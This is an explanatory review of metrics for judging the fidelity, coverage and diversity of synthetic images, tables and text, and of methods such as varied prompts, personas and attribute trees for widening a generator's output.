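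Coverage responds better than recall when a generator increasingly favours one mode. Naeem and colleagues started with a distribution with ten modes and gradually moved the generated points from nine of them into the tenth. Recall hardly changed until the tenth mode held 90% of the points, whereas Coverage fell steadily.

Coverage is much less useful for detecting a single missing rare mode. If otters make up 0.5% of the nature reserve's photographs and the generator never produces one, Coverage drops by about 0.005, which sampling noise could easily hide. The reserve's managers would do better to compute Coverage separately for each species.

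Precision, recall and Coverage also fail to detect copying. A generator that returned the reference photographs would score perfectly on all three but add nothing to the real data.

### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Alaa and colleagues took a different approach in 2022. They use one large ball instead of many small ones, and for tables they train a network on the real data to produce embeddings that fit inside it. Let *S*_α be the smallest ball that contains a share α of the real points, and let *P*_α, the *alpha-precision*, be the share of generated points inside that ball. If the distributions match, *P*_α = α for every α, so the ball that holds 90% of the real points also holds 90% of the generated ones. The integrated score adds up the departures from this line:

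integrated alpha-precision = 1 − 2∫₀¹ |*P*_α − α| dα

*Beta-recall* uses the smallest ball that contains a share β of the generated points. A real point is covered if the nearest generated point in that ball lies within the real point's own *k*-nearest-neighbour ball, and *R*_β is the share of real points covered. Integrated beta-recall has the same formula as integrated alpha-precision, with *R*_β and β in place of *P*_α and α.

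Both integrated scores are ideally 1. With finite samples, beta-recall is a little lower because it equals Coverage at β = 1.

Like FID, the integrated score can be the same for generators that fail in different ways. If every generated point sits at the centre of the real data, *P*_α is 1 for every α above zero, the integral is ½ and the score is 0. If every generated point lies outside the real data, *P*_α is 0 throughout and the score is also 0. The full curve would distinguish the two generators, but most users report only the integrated score.

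### Counting matched training images

Dombrowski and colleagues used their *image retrieval score* to estimate how much of ImageNet a diffusion model reproduces. The score depends on how often generated images share the same closest training image, rather than on balls. If the matches are spread evenly over *S* training images, *n* generated images should match about *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*n*) different ones.

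Suppose the managers have 1,000 real photographs, generate 1,000 images and match each one to its closest photograph, finding 432 different matches. A generator that drew evenly on all 1,000 photographs would match about 632 of them, and one that drew evenly on only 500 would match about 432, so this generator seems to reach only half the photographs. This extrapolation is useful because a small batch always misses many photographs by chance. The score needs a separate check on fidelity, because every generated image has a closest photograph, however different the two are. A watercolour otter would still count as a match for some photograph of an otter.

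### Sanity checks with known answers

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, turned failures reported in earlier papers into simple tests and added a few of their own. Each test uses artificial distributions for which the right behaviour is known. In one, the generated points move past the real ones, and every score should rise until the two coincide and then fall. Most tests used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points, and many ran in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, with a score having to pass in all three.

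The 15 experiments give 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Some concern the general shape of the result, while others require particular values, usually within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The table shows how many criteria each of the six pairs of scores passes.

| Pair of scores | Fidelity score: passes out of 30 | Coverage score: passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 18 | 13 |
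| Integrated alpha-precision and beta-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The last three pairs are attempts to fix the older ones. Precision Cover and Recall Cover count a ball only if it contains several points from the other set. The symmetric scores compute each quantity once with balls around the real points and once with balls around the generated points, then keep the lower result. The probabilistic scores replace the hard edge of each ball with a gradual decline away from its center.

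Coverage did well at what most users want from it. Its scores had the right values and followed a curve of the right shape as the distributions moved apart, with or without an outlier, and as modes disappeared, one at a time or all together. But it failed when the generated data had the wrong spread, when one wide mode replaced two separate ones, and when the generator added modes that the real data lacked.

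That last failure is debatable. The number of generated points stayed at 1,000, so adding five invented modes to the five real ones left only half the points for the real modes. By the formula above, Coverage should fall from about 0.97 to 0.87. Räisä and colleagues count this drop as an error because every real mode is still present, but someone who cares about proportions would call it correct.

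#### Dataset size

In two experiments, the real and generated points filled cubes that overlapped in 20% of their volume, so a good score should have settled near 0.2 as the samples grew. When both samples grew together, no score had settled by 1,000 points, and many were still changing at around 10,000. One reason is that the balls around real points shrink as more real points are added. In eight dimensions, ten times as many points bring neighbours about 25% closer together, so a generated point that was inside a ball can end up outside it. The choice of which incomplete records to discard can therefore change a generator's score even if the generator stays the same.

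The scores were also far from 0.2, because in many dimensions two cubes can be practically the same when measured by distance and still share little of their volume. In 64 dimensions, a shift of just 0.025 along each axis reduces the overlap to 20%. That shift moves the cube by a total distance of only 0.2, while two random points in it are typically about 3.3 apart.

#### High dimension

Another test placed the real points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and the generated points on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. The sets share no points, so every score should be low when the radii differ greatly.

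In 128 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so two real points are about √2, or 1.41, apart. Among 1,000 points, the fifth-nearest neighbour is about 1.24 away. A generated point at radius 0.1 is about 1.005 from every real point, so it falls inside all 1,000 balls. Precision and Coverage are then both 1, and Density is 1,000/5 = 200. Räisä and colleagues observed Density values of about 200 in a test where the best possible generator would have scored 1.

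The symmetric scores were designed for this problem and were the only pair in which both scores passed, but they failed many of the basic tests.

#### One variable that differs

A synthetic medical table could be perfect except for one badly wrong column. Räisä and colleagues simulated this kind of error by shifting one variable by six standard deviations and adding up to 1,000 variables with the same distribution in the real and synthetic data. The average squared distance between two real points is twice the number of variables, and between a real and a synthetic point it is 36 more. The shift therefore raises the average from 4 to 40 with two variables, but only from 2,002 to 2,038 with 1,001. With 1,001 variables, the distance grows by less than 1%, and chance variation in squared distance between pairs of points is more than twice the increase from the shift.

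Every score failed the shape criterion for this test. Alpha-precision and beta-recall came closest to passing, which the researchers attribute to their trained embedding. A developer can find this fault much more easily by comparing columns one at a time.

No score could reliably distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones either, although real tables are full of counts and ages.

#### Advice and objections

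Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that at best they can rank generators. They advise developers to test how much dataset size affects the ranking, and to use a score only if they can argue that its known failures don't arise in their data or don't matter. They recommend avoiding improved precision, improved recall and symmetric precision if outliers are a concern. For detecting lost or invented modes, they prefer improved precision and the two probabilistic scores. If several scores seem suitable, they suggest computing all of them to see whether the results agree.

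Räisä and colleagues also answer three possible objections. The first is that toy distributions are unlike real data. They reply that only artificial data has known right answers, and that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second is that particular tests are irrelevant or badly designed. They accept that some may be, but every score failed so many tests that it would still do poorly if a few were removed. The third is that an imperfect score can still be useful. They agree, as long as its users know where it fails.

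These replies support the general warning better than they support the exact counts. A score that misses a threshold by 0.01 is marked as a failure, just as a nonsensical one is, and many criteria come from overlapping experiments. Coverage passes 13 tests, including most of those on missing modes, so it is more useful for finding gaps than its total suggests.

### Scores proposed since the checks

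*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) tries to fix Density and Coverage. *Clipped Density* shrinks any ball larger than the median to the median size and caps each generated point's contribution at 1. It then divides the result by the real data's score against itself. *Clipped Coverage* gives a real point full credit only if its ball contains at least *k* generated points, and partial credit for fewer. A final correction makes both scores fall linearly as bad examples replace good ones, so a score of 0.4 means the generated set is as good as one with 40% real examples and 60% noise.

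A model called RESFLOW shows why clipping matters. Its imitations of CIFAR-10 photographs had a Density of 2.47, the highest of the 13 generators tested. But 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real photographs contained no generated image, so its Coverage was about 3%. Four balls contained more than 10,000 generated images each. These balls surrounded unusual photographs, including an almost entirely grey ship and a cat on an object of its own colour. After Salvy and colleagues clipped the balls, RESFLOW's score fell to 0.00.

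Salvy and colleagues also ran both scores through the checks of Räisä and colleagues, using the original code. Clipped Density passed 19 criteria, one more than Density, and Clipped Coverage passed 14, one more than Coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two, it scored 0.947 and 0.941 where the minimum was 0.95. The other two come from the test with invented modes, where they argue that a score that accounts for proportions *should* fall. Accepting all four objections would raise Clipped Coverage's total to 18.

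#### Correcting distorted neighbourhoods

The same researchers later traced many of the remaining failures to *hubness*. In high-dimensional data, some points are near neighbours of many others, while some are near neighbours of none. A generated point that happens to be a hub can cover dozens of real points that it doesn't resemble. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, found one generated bedroom image that lay in the neighbourhoods of 64 real ones.

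The correction stretches distances around real points in crowded regions and shrinks them in sparse ones until every real point is equally far, on average, from its neighbours. It then scales the distances around each generated point to match those around nearby real points, and discards the point if it needs a very different scaling from theirs. After the correction, the bedroom lay in only four neighbourhoods.

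Salvy and colleagues reran the checks with 10,000 points in most tests and some revised criteria, so the totals are not comparable with the earlier ones. With the correction, Clipped Density passed 23 checks instead of 18, and Clipped Coverage passed 22 instead of 18. Both scores still failed the tests with a single differing variable, whole numbers and overlapping cubes.

One of the revisions concerns a generator whose output is too narrow. Räisä and colleagues expected such output to have high fidelity, but Salvy and colleagues require low fidelity because, in 64 dimensions, points from a normal distribution lie in a thin shell about 8 standard deviations from the centre. A much narrower distribution occupies the empty space inside that shell, so requiring low fidelity seems right if fidelity means closeness to real examples.

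The correction can reverse a conclusion. Salvy and colleagues scored a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with and without guidance, which usually makes images more typical and less varied. Guidance raised the uncorrected Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 but lowered the corrected score from 0.79 to 0.55. They expected a decrease, so they take it as evidence that the correction works. In their earlier paper, they had accepted the increase as real and attributed it to denser coverage of the common kinds of image. No one knows this model's true coverage, so the example is stronger evidence that hubness can change whether guidance appears to raise or lower coverage than that either result is correct.

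#### Matching points one to one

Under the original Coverage score, one generated point can cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) prevents this by pairing real points one-to-one with generated points inside their balls, making as many pairs as possible. The new coverage score is the share of real points that are paired. Subtracting it from the original score gives the share of real points that are covered but unpaired, and the surplus of generated points inside the real balls measures crowding.

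The set 0.5, 3.5, …, 27.5 from the earlier example has an ordinary Coverage of 0.7. Its new score is 0.4, because only four generated points lie near the real data and so at most four pairs can form. The ten copies of 4.5 still score 0.2, with a crowding score of 0.8 because eight of them are unpaired.

*CADMA* cites the checks of Räisä and colleagues, but its main experiments move or replace generated points from several modes and compare each score with a reference that falls in proportion to the share of points changed. Over four such experiments, the average error was 0.209 for Coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for the new score. Scores that account for proportions have an advantage under this reference. Recall had an error of 0.213, but it was designed to measure whether the generator can reach a region at all, and the generator still could in the intermediate stages.

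Scores based on optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, avoid nearest-neighbour balls altogether. Wang and colleagues built theirs for text.

### How the embedding changes the verdict

Changing the embedding network can change a score even when the images and the formula stay the same. For generated handwritten digits that looked convincing, Naeem and colleagues measured a Density of 0.047 with a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.491 with an untrained network with random weights. For generated spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits, Coverage was 0.020 with the trained network and 0.653 with the random one. The generated recordings were poor but included a variety of digits, so they trust the higher figure and recommend random networks for data unlike ordinary photographs. The trained network's embeddings had 4,096 numbers and the random network's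 only 64, so training may not explain the whole difference in scores.

Inception is no longer the usual embedding network for ordinary photographs. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites Stein and colleagues (2023), who found that Inception's embeddings agreed poorly with people's judgements of modern generators and recommended DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

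Salvy and colleagues reached a similar result with 42 sets of generated images. They compared several fidelity scores with how often volunteers mistook generated images for real ones. With Inception or an older network called VGG16, almost none of the scores correlated significantly with the volunteers' errors. With DINOv2, the correlation for Clipped Density was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on ImageNet. On a set of faces, none of the scores correlated significantly with the errors, whichever network was used.

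Newer embedding networks are not always better for measuring fidelity and coverage. DINOv3 embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for DINOv2, and suffer more from hubness. On ImageNet, 20% of real images were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other image with DINOv3, compared with 10% with DINOv2. Correcting for hubness in DINOv3 raised Clipped Density's correlation with human errors on ImageNet from 0.67 to 0.82. But the correction usually hurt scores that are sensitive to outliers, such as precision and Density.

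Agreement with people is also a weak test of a coverage score. The volunteers judged images one at a time, so they could not notice that a species was missing. Clipped Coverage still correlated strongly with their errors on three of the four image collections, probably because the generators that made the most realistic images also tended to cover more of the real data. A developer can test whether an embedding is suitable for measuring coverage by removing a known part of a real dataset, such as all the winter photographs, and checking that the score falls.

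## Measuring spread in text, and whether the scores predict training results

Developers who generate text often have no real dataset to compare it with, so many scores for text measure only diversity. Others compare the generated text with reference data, as the scores for images do. Researchers have tested both kinds by training models on many datasets and checking whether the datasets with higher scores produced better models.

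### Scores that need no reference data

The simplest scores count words. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) defines *distinct-n* as the number of different sequences of *n* consecutive words divided by the total number of such sequences. "The deer saw the deer" contains four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. The score ignores meaning, so two paraphrases of one sentence can count as entirely different. It also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of similar size.

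Schaffelder and Gatt instead measured how quickly new words appear as the amount of text increases. Vocabulary grew much faster in human answers than in language models' answers. The average distance between embeddings differed little, at 0.971 for human answers and 0.951 for synthetic ones.

That average, the *mean pairwise distance*, is nevertheless the most commonly used score based on embeddings, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). One of its weaknesses is that duplicates barely lower it. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples consists of 100 different ones, each appearing 100 times, and any two different examples are a distance of 1 apart. Two examples picked at random are copies of each other only about 1% of the time, so the mean distance is about 0.99, compared with 1 for 10,000 different examples.

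*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing with real instructions for chatbots. A random selection of 10,000 instructions had a mean distance of 0.634, and so did a set of the same size containing only 100 distinct instructions, but the model trained on the set with duplicates did far worse.

The *Vendi score* handles duplicates better. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. For *n* examples, one fills an *n* × *n* table *K* with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for examples with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. One then divides the table by *n* and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are, roughly, the shares of the variation that lie along independent directions. They add up to 1, and the score is the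 exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If four examples are completely unlike each other, *K* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing *K* by 4 gives four eigenvalues of ¼, whose entropy is log 4, so the score is 4. If the examples are instead two pairs of duplicates, *K* contains two 2×2 blocks of ones. The eigenvalues after dividing by 4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0, whose entropy is log 2, so the score is 2.

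The score also responds to how features combine. Suppose each of four stories has a knight or a pilot as its hero and a castle or a desert as its setting, and each shared feature adds 0.5 to the similarity of two stories. One batch has two stories about knights in castles and two about pilots in deserts. Another has one story for each of the four combinations. The average similarity between two stories is ⅓ in both batches, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. (G-Vendi, a later variant, applies the formula to the gradients that examples produce in a model.)

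Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, proposed *DCScore*, which treats every example as its own category and measures how easily a classifier could tell it from the rest:

DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(*K*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*K*ᵢⱼ/τ)]

The setting τ controls how sharply the score separates similar examples. The table compares the scores for small sets in which any two examples are either identical or completely different.

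| Four examples | Mean distance | Vendi score | DCScore (τ = 0.1) | DCScore (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Three copies and one other | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Four copies | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small τ, DCScore counts the distinct examples here and ignores their proportions, while the Vendi score falls when one kind dominates. But on real text, Zhu and colleagues found that lowering τ generally weakened DCScore's correlation with the generator's sampling temperature, and sometimes reversed it. A likely reason is that texts with even a slight difference then count as completely different, so every dataset scores close to *n*.

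DCScore is often faster to compute than the Vendi score. The time to compute the Vendi score's eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of examples, while the time to compute DCScore's sum grows with the square. For 64,000 texts and one common similarity function, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. When similarity is the dot product of embeddings, the Vendi score can be computed with a shortcut, and it took 76 seconds compared with 112 for DCScore.

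To check that the scores measure diversity, Zhu and colleagues generated text at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and compared each score's ranking of the datasets with their temperatures. The rank correlations for DCScore, the Vendi score and the older distinct-n were all between 0.97 and 1, so this test can't show whether the newer scores are better. Higher temperatures also produce more mistakes, so a score that only counted mistakes might have passed too.

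### High scores for nonsense

The Vendi score is highest when no two examples have anything in common, so random noise scores very well. Suppose a program writes 1,000 strings of random letters, and similarity is the share of words that two texts have in common. Almost no word appears twice, so the Vendi score is close to 1,000 and distinct-1 is close to 1. A thousand sensible questions about the animals in a nature reserve would score lower on both, because they share words such as "deer" and "where". If similarity is measured with a neural network's embeddings instead, the gibberish might get a low Vendi score because its embeddings happen to be close together, but a developer can't rely on that. Friedman and Dieng, who proposed the Vendi score, say users should pair it with a measure of quality.

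Incoherent output can inflate these scores in ordinary use too. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on writing sentences that had to include certain concepts. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.1 for diversity, compared with 16.3 for a Qwen model, but the Llama model's answers were long-winded and often left out the required concepts. Fine-tuning it on better examples raised its overall score, which combines quality and diversity, from 16.1 to 44.7.

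The scores also give conflicting results on sensible text. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based scores on three components of diversity: how many kinds of example a dataset has (*variety*), how evenly its examples are spread across those kinds (*balance*) and how different the kinds are (*disparity*). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets, of 10,000 examples each, in which only that component changed. They then checked whether each score put the five in the right order.

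Six scores did so almost perfectly for all three components on artificial points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures its structure, did best on the sentences. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, whose correlation was about half what it had been on the artificial points.

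Part of the drop may come from noise in the labels, since about 18% of the checked sentences were not about the topic of their article. Mean pairwise distance detected balance poorly with one embedding network and well with another. With a network trained to recognise writing style, the scores could not track topics at all. Since all the sentences came from Wikipedia, the benchmark does not test how nonsense affects the scores.

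### Dividing the cost of transport

Comparing generated text with reference text is a more direct way to catch nonsense. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a well-known score that does this. As Wang and colleagues describe it, MAUVE traces a frontier that roughly shows how much coverage falls as fidelity improves, or the reverse. It does not give separate numbers for fidelity and coverage, as precision and recall do. But precision and recall depend on nearest-neighbour balls, so they have the flaws that the checks on image scores exposed.

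In July 2026, Wang and colleagues split the Wasserstein distance, *W*, into two scores. If each generated text is a pile of sand and each reference text is a hole, *W* is the smallest average distance the sand can travel to fill every hole exactly.

Now suppose that a hole can take any amount of sand, including none. Each pile goes to its nearest hole, and the average distance the sand moves drops to *N*, the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text. Generated texts far from any reference text raise *N*, and wrong proportions raise the difference, *W* − *N*, which can't be negative because the second plan has fewer restrictions.

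To put both costs on a common scale, Wang and colleagues divide them by κ, the average distance between two reference texts drawn at random:

fidelity = exp(−*N*/κ)

coverage = exp(−(*W* − *N*)/κ)

fidelity × coverage = exp(−*W*/κ)

Each score is at most 1, and their product is a rescaled Wasserstein distance. The second score, which Wang and colleagues call "diversity", depends on the reference, so random strings would not raise it just by differing from one another.

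Suppose half the reference texts sit at 0 on a line and half at 10. Two random reference texts are equally likely to coincide or to be 10 apart, so their average distance, κ, is 5. If a generator puts all its texts at 1, *N* is 1. Matching the reference texts requires moving half the generated texts a distance of 1 and the other half a distance of 9, so the average move, *W*, is 5. Fidelity is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and coverage is exp(−0.8), or 0.45. If the generator instead puts half its texts at 1 and half at 9, *W* and *N* are both 1. Fidelity stays at 0.82 and coverage rises to 1.

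The coverage score also requires the right proportions, so it can rate a generator that omits a rare kind of text above one that produces too much of it. Suppose 90% of the reference texts are at 0 and 10% are at 10, so that κ is 1.8. A generator that puts all its texts at 0 has a *W* of 1 and a coverage of 0.57. A generator that produces both kinds equally often has a *W* of 4 and a coverage of only 0.11. The score therefore suits a developer who wants synthetic data in the same proportions as the real data. A developer who deliberately produces extra rare examples would first need to adjust the reference to the intended proportions.

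### Labelled topics and school mathematics

Wang and colleagues first tested the two scores on real text whose topics they knew. They assembled ten collections, five of academic papers and five of Wikipedia articles, with ten topics in each. They used half the text on every topic as the reference. From the other half they built ten datasets per collection, increasing the number of topics from one to ten. They summarised each dataset as a set of weighted clusters before computing the scores.

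Coverage rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per topic. Fidelity should have stayed level, because every topic was also in the reference, and it showed no significant trend in eight of the ten collections. In a separate test, matching topics were replaced one at a time with unrelated ones, such as computer science papers with papers on physics, philosophy and art. Fidelity fell, as it should, but by just under 0.01 per topic. At that rate, replacing all ten topics would lower the score by only about 0.1, so a fidelity of, for example, 0.8 means little without a baseline from matching text.

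The second experiment used synthetic training data based on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with about 7,400 for training and 1,300 for testing. Wang and colleagues took the first 0.1% of the training problems (about seven) as seeds and had a language model, GPT-4.1, write 999 variations on each. They repeated this with 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the problems, reducing the number of variations per seed to keep the seven datasets about the same size. The largest set of seeds had about 740 problems, with nine variations on each. Each dataset also included its seeds. A second model, GPT-5.2, wrote the solutions.

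As the reference, they used one generated variation of each training problem. They did not use the original problems because synthetic problems also differ from them in style, and that difference would have affected the scores. The embeddings formed no clear clusters, so this time they compared individual texts.

They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on each dataset and tested it on the real test problems. Across the seven datasets, coverage correlated with accuracy at *r* = 0.973. The correlation for fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.099). In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose with the number of seeds.

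The broader datasets also contained more of the original GSM8K problems, which might have helped on the test. But a model trained on the synthetic reference, which contained none of those problems, did better than one trained on the full original training set. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the variety of the problems was responsible for the better results.

With only seven datasets, both correlations are uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.996 for coverage and −0.95 to 0.17 for fidelity, so the relation with fidelity could be anything from strongly negative to weakly positive.

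The experiment's design also favoured the coverage score. Each of the seven datasets uses more seeds than the one before, and accuracy broadly rises with the number of seeds. Any score that rises in the same order will therefore correlate with accuracy, including the number of seeds itself. Fidelity stayed nearly the same because the same models wrote all the problems in the same way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fidelity matters, or whether the coverage score could be used to choose between datasets from different generators.

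The synthetic reference also limits the method's use. Wang and colleagues needed all the original problems to make it, and a developer who had them could use them as seeds and avoid the narrow datasets. If the generating model never writes a certain type of problem, the reference will lack it too, and the coverage score won't reveal the gap. The high accuracy of the model trained on the reference suggests that no such gap was serious here.

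### Forecasting results on other tasks

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 53 datasets of 10,000 instructions and answers each. They selected most of these from a common pool by different methods, such as choosing examples that were far apart or taking equal numbers from each cluster. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on every dataset and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a further 25, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers. The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations between each score and the grades.

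| Score | What it measures | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of words that are different | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Total pairwise distance (cosine) | Distance between all pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of unlike examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | How close the pool's examples are to a selected one | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | How evenly the selection fills the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
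| NovelSum | Distance, adjusted for rank and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

*NovelSum*, their own score, adds up the distances from each example to all the others, with the most weight on the nearest ones, so duplicates lower it sharply. It also stretches distances in crowded parts of the data pool, on the reasoning that two similar-looking mathematics or programming problems can still teach different things. The score therefore depends on the pool as well as the dataset.

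These details made a large difference. Without the extra weight on near neighbours, NovelSum's correlation for LLaMA fell from 0.97 to 0.55, and doubling the strength of the density adjustment reduced it to 0.76. Results that depend so much on the settings may not carry over to other data, but the same settings also worked well for Qwen. The drop for facility location, from 0.77 to 0.08, shows how much a score can depend on the model and its embeddings. (Yang and colleagues used each model's own embeddings to compute the scores.)

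They removed anomalous examples and kept the datasets the same size, and they attribute the remaining differences in performance to diversity. But their comparison also included samples from other collections, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which may differ in quality, and the heavily duplicated sets, which produced very poor models. A score can correlate strongly with performance by separating such extremes from the rest, even if it can't rank the reasonable candidates a developer would choose among.

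In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage using a language model's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down that activity into many separate features, such as one that responds to questions about burglary. They then used another language model to pick out the features relevant to the task. Their score is the fraction of the reference dataset's relevant features that at least one generated example also activates.

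Across synthetic datasets for training a detector of toxic requests, this score correlated with performance at *r* = 0.95. For the other tasks, which included following instructions and judging which of two answers is better, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.88. The datasets came from different generation methods, so they may differ in many ways besides coverage. The score also depends on how a model labels the features. When two people checked samples of the features the model had marked as relevant, they both agreed with its labels on about 85%.

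Word counts did badly here too, as distinct-1 and distinct-2 correlated with the toxicity detector's performance at −0.58 and −0.33. The entropy of two-word sequences, which is higher when a dataset uses many sequences evenly, correlated at +0.57. A dataset can have a high distinct-1 because of unusual words that have nothing to do with toxicity, and Li and colleagues suggest that such words dilute the useful signals. These results and the negative figures for the type-token ratio are a good reason not to choose training data by the share of different words alone.

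Su and colleagues warn that a score can correlate with training results without measuring diversity, because it may reflect something else that helps the model. Other factors can also hide the effect of diversity, as in the small training test that Zhu and colleagues ran for DCScore. They trained text classifiers on data generated at three temperatures, with and without examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | Temperature | DCScore | Accuracy (%) |
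|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.2 | 482 | 89.1 |
| Without examples | 0.7 | 1,745 | 89.7 |
| Without examples | 1.2 | 2,082 | 90.4 |
| With examples | 0.2 | 1,376 | 70.1 |
| With examples | 0.7 | 1,958 | 73.2 |
| With examples | 1.2 | 2,048 | 73.4 |

Within each type of prompt, classifier accuracy rises with DCScore, but this doesn't always hold between types. The least diverse dataset made without examples had a lower DCScore than the most diverse one made with examples, yet its classifier was almost 16 percentage points more accurate.

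Combining diversity with measures of quality may be safer, though the evidence is modest. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that it writes examples of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, for training detectors. Researchers usually choose the strength of the adjustment using a score that combines how often the behaviour appears with how coherent the text is. Across 112 configurations, adding a diversity term to this score made its correlation with the detectors' performance positive for every behaviour and dataset tested. For answers unfaithful to their source, adding the variety of word sequences raised the correlation from slightly below zero to 0.27. The highest correlation for any combination was 0.49, which means the score accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance.

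## Making a generator spread out while staying realistic

Raising the temperature can make a generator repeat itself less, but it also brings in more mistakes. Most methods for widening its output instead change what it has to produce, for example by naming a different topic in each prompt. Every such method needs a source of variety and a way to keep the results realistic.

### Varying the prompt

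The easiest method for text is to change the prompt for every example. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in models trained on synthetic biographies, does this in two ways. In one, the prompt asks for a biography of someone in a given profession and includes three human-written examples, newly sampled each time. In the other, the model receives the opening words of a real biography and writes the rest. Both methods get their variety and realism from the same collection of real text, so they are unlikely to add much that the collection lacks.

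A developer without real examples can list attributes and combine them at random. For questions about the nature reserve, ten species, four seasons, five kinds of weather and six activities give 1,200 combinations. Each is equally likely to be picked, even if the model would rarely have chosen it unprompted. But some combinations never occur in reality, and the list leaves out anything the developer didn't think of.

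Personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, are a popular kind of attribute. NVIDIA's software for generating data, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), bases them on census tables and name statistics so that the imaginary population resembles a real one. The software picks a persona, then generates a question or conversation from that person's point of view. The public collection has ten regional datasets, covering a combined population of about 2.4 billion.

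A new persona may change only the surface of an example. A problem about a baker's loaves and one about a pilot's suitcases look different but may need the same division. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prismatic Synthesis* with two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems, one made from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, the other from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. They trained a separate model on 10,000 problems from each set. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the model trained on varied seeds reached 54.8% of a reference model's accuracy, and the one trained on varied personas reached 38.2%. With 50,000 problems, the figures were 63.5% and 42.1%. Yet the set with varied personas had the higher Vendi score, a measure of diversity computed here from ordinary text embeddings.

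### Dividing the subject into a tree

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TreeSynth*, have language models work out the attributes as they go. The procedure starts from a written description of the data, such as "school mathematics problems", and needs no examples:

1. A model writes ten examples that fit the description and differ as much as possible.
2. A model picks the one property that best separates them, such as the type of number involved, and sorts them by its values (whole numbers, fractions).
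3. A model adds values that the ten examples missed, such as decimals and percentages.
4. Each value becomes a branch, and steps 1 to 3 repeat on every branch until the tree is four levels deep.
5. For each leaf, a model writes ten examples with all the properties on the path that leads to it.

If a property has too many values to list, one branch stands for all of them, and the program picks a value at random when it needs one. The tree replaces one repeated prompt with thousands of different ones. Only the description and the model's knowledge keep the examples within the target distribution.

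Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce 100,000 problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and another 100,000 in the style of MATH (competition problems). They compared these with the human-written training sets, with 100,000 examples generated by repeating one prompt, and with data from Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing problems into new ones. The table shows the average similarity between examples in each dataset (lower means more diverse) and the accuracy of two models fine-tuned on it.

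| Training data | GSM8K similarity | GSM8K, Llama 8B (%) | GSM8K, Qwen 7B (%) | MATH similarity | MATH, Llama 8B (%) | MATH, Qwen 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.40 | 58.2 | 68.8 | 0.16 | 19.5 | 47.7 |
| Repeated prompt | 0.45 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 0.29 | 24.3 | 62.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | 0.39 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 0.19 | 24.6 | 45.3 |
| TreeSynth | 0.35 | 66.7 | 86.4 | 0.12 | 30.3 | 66.8 |

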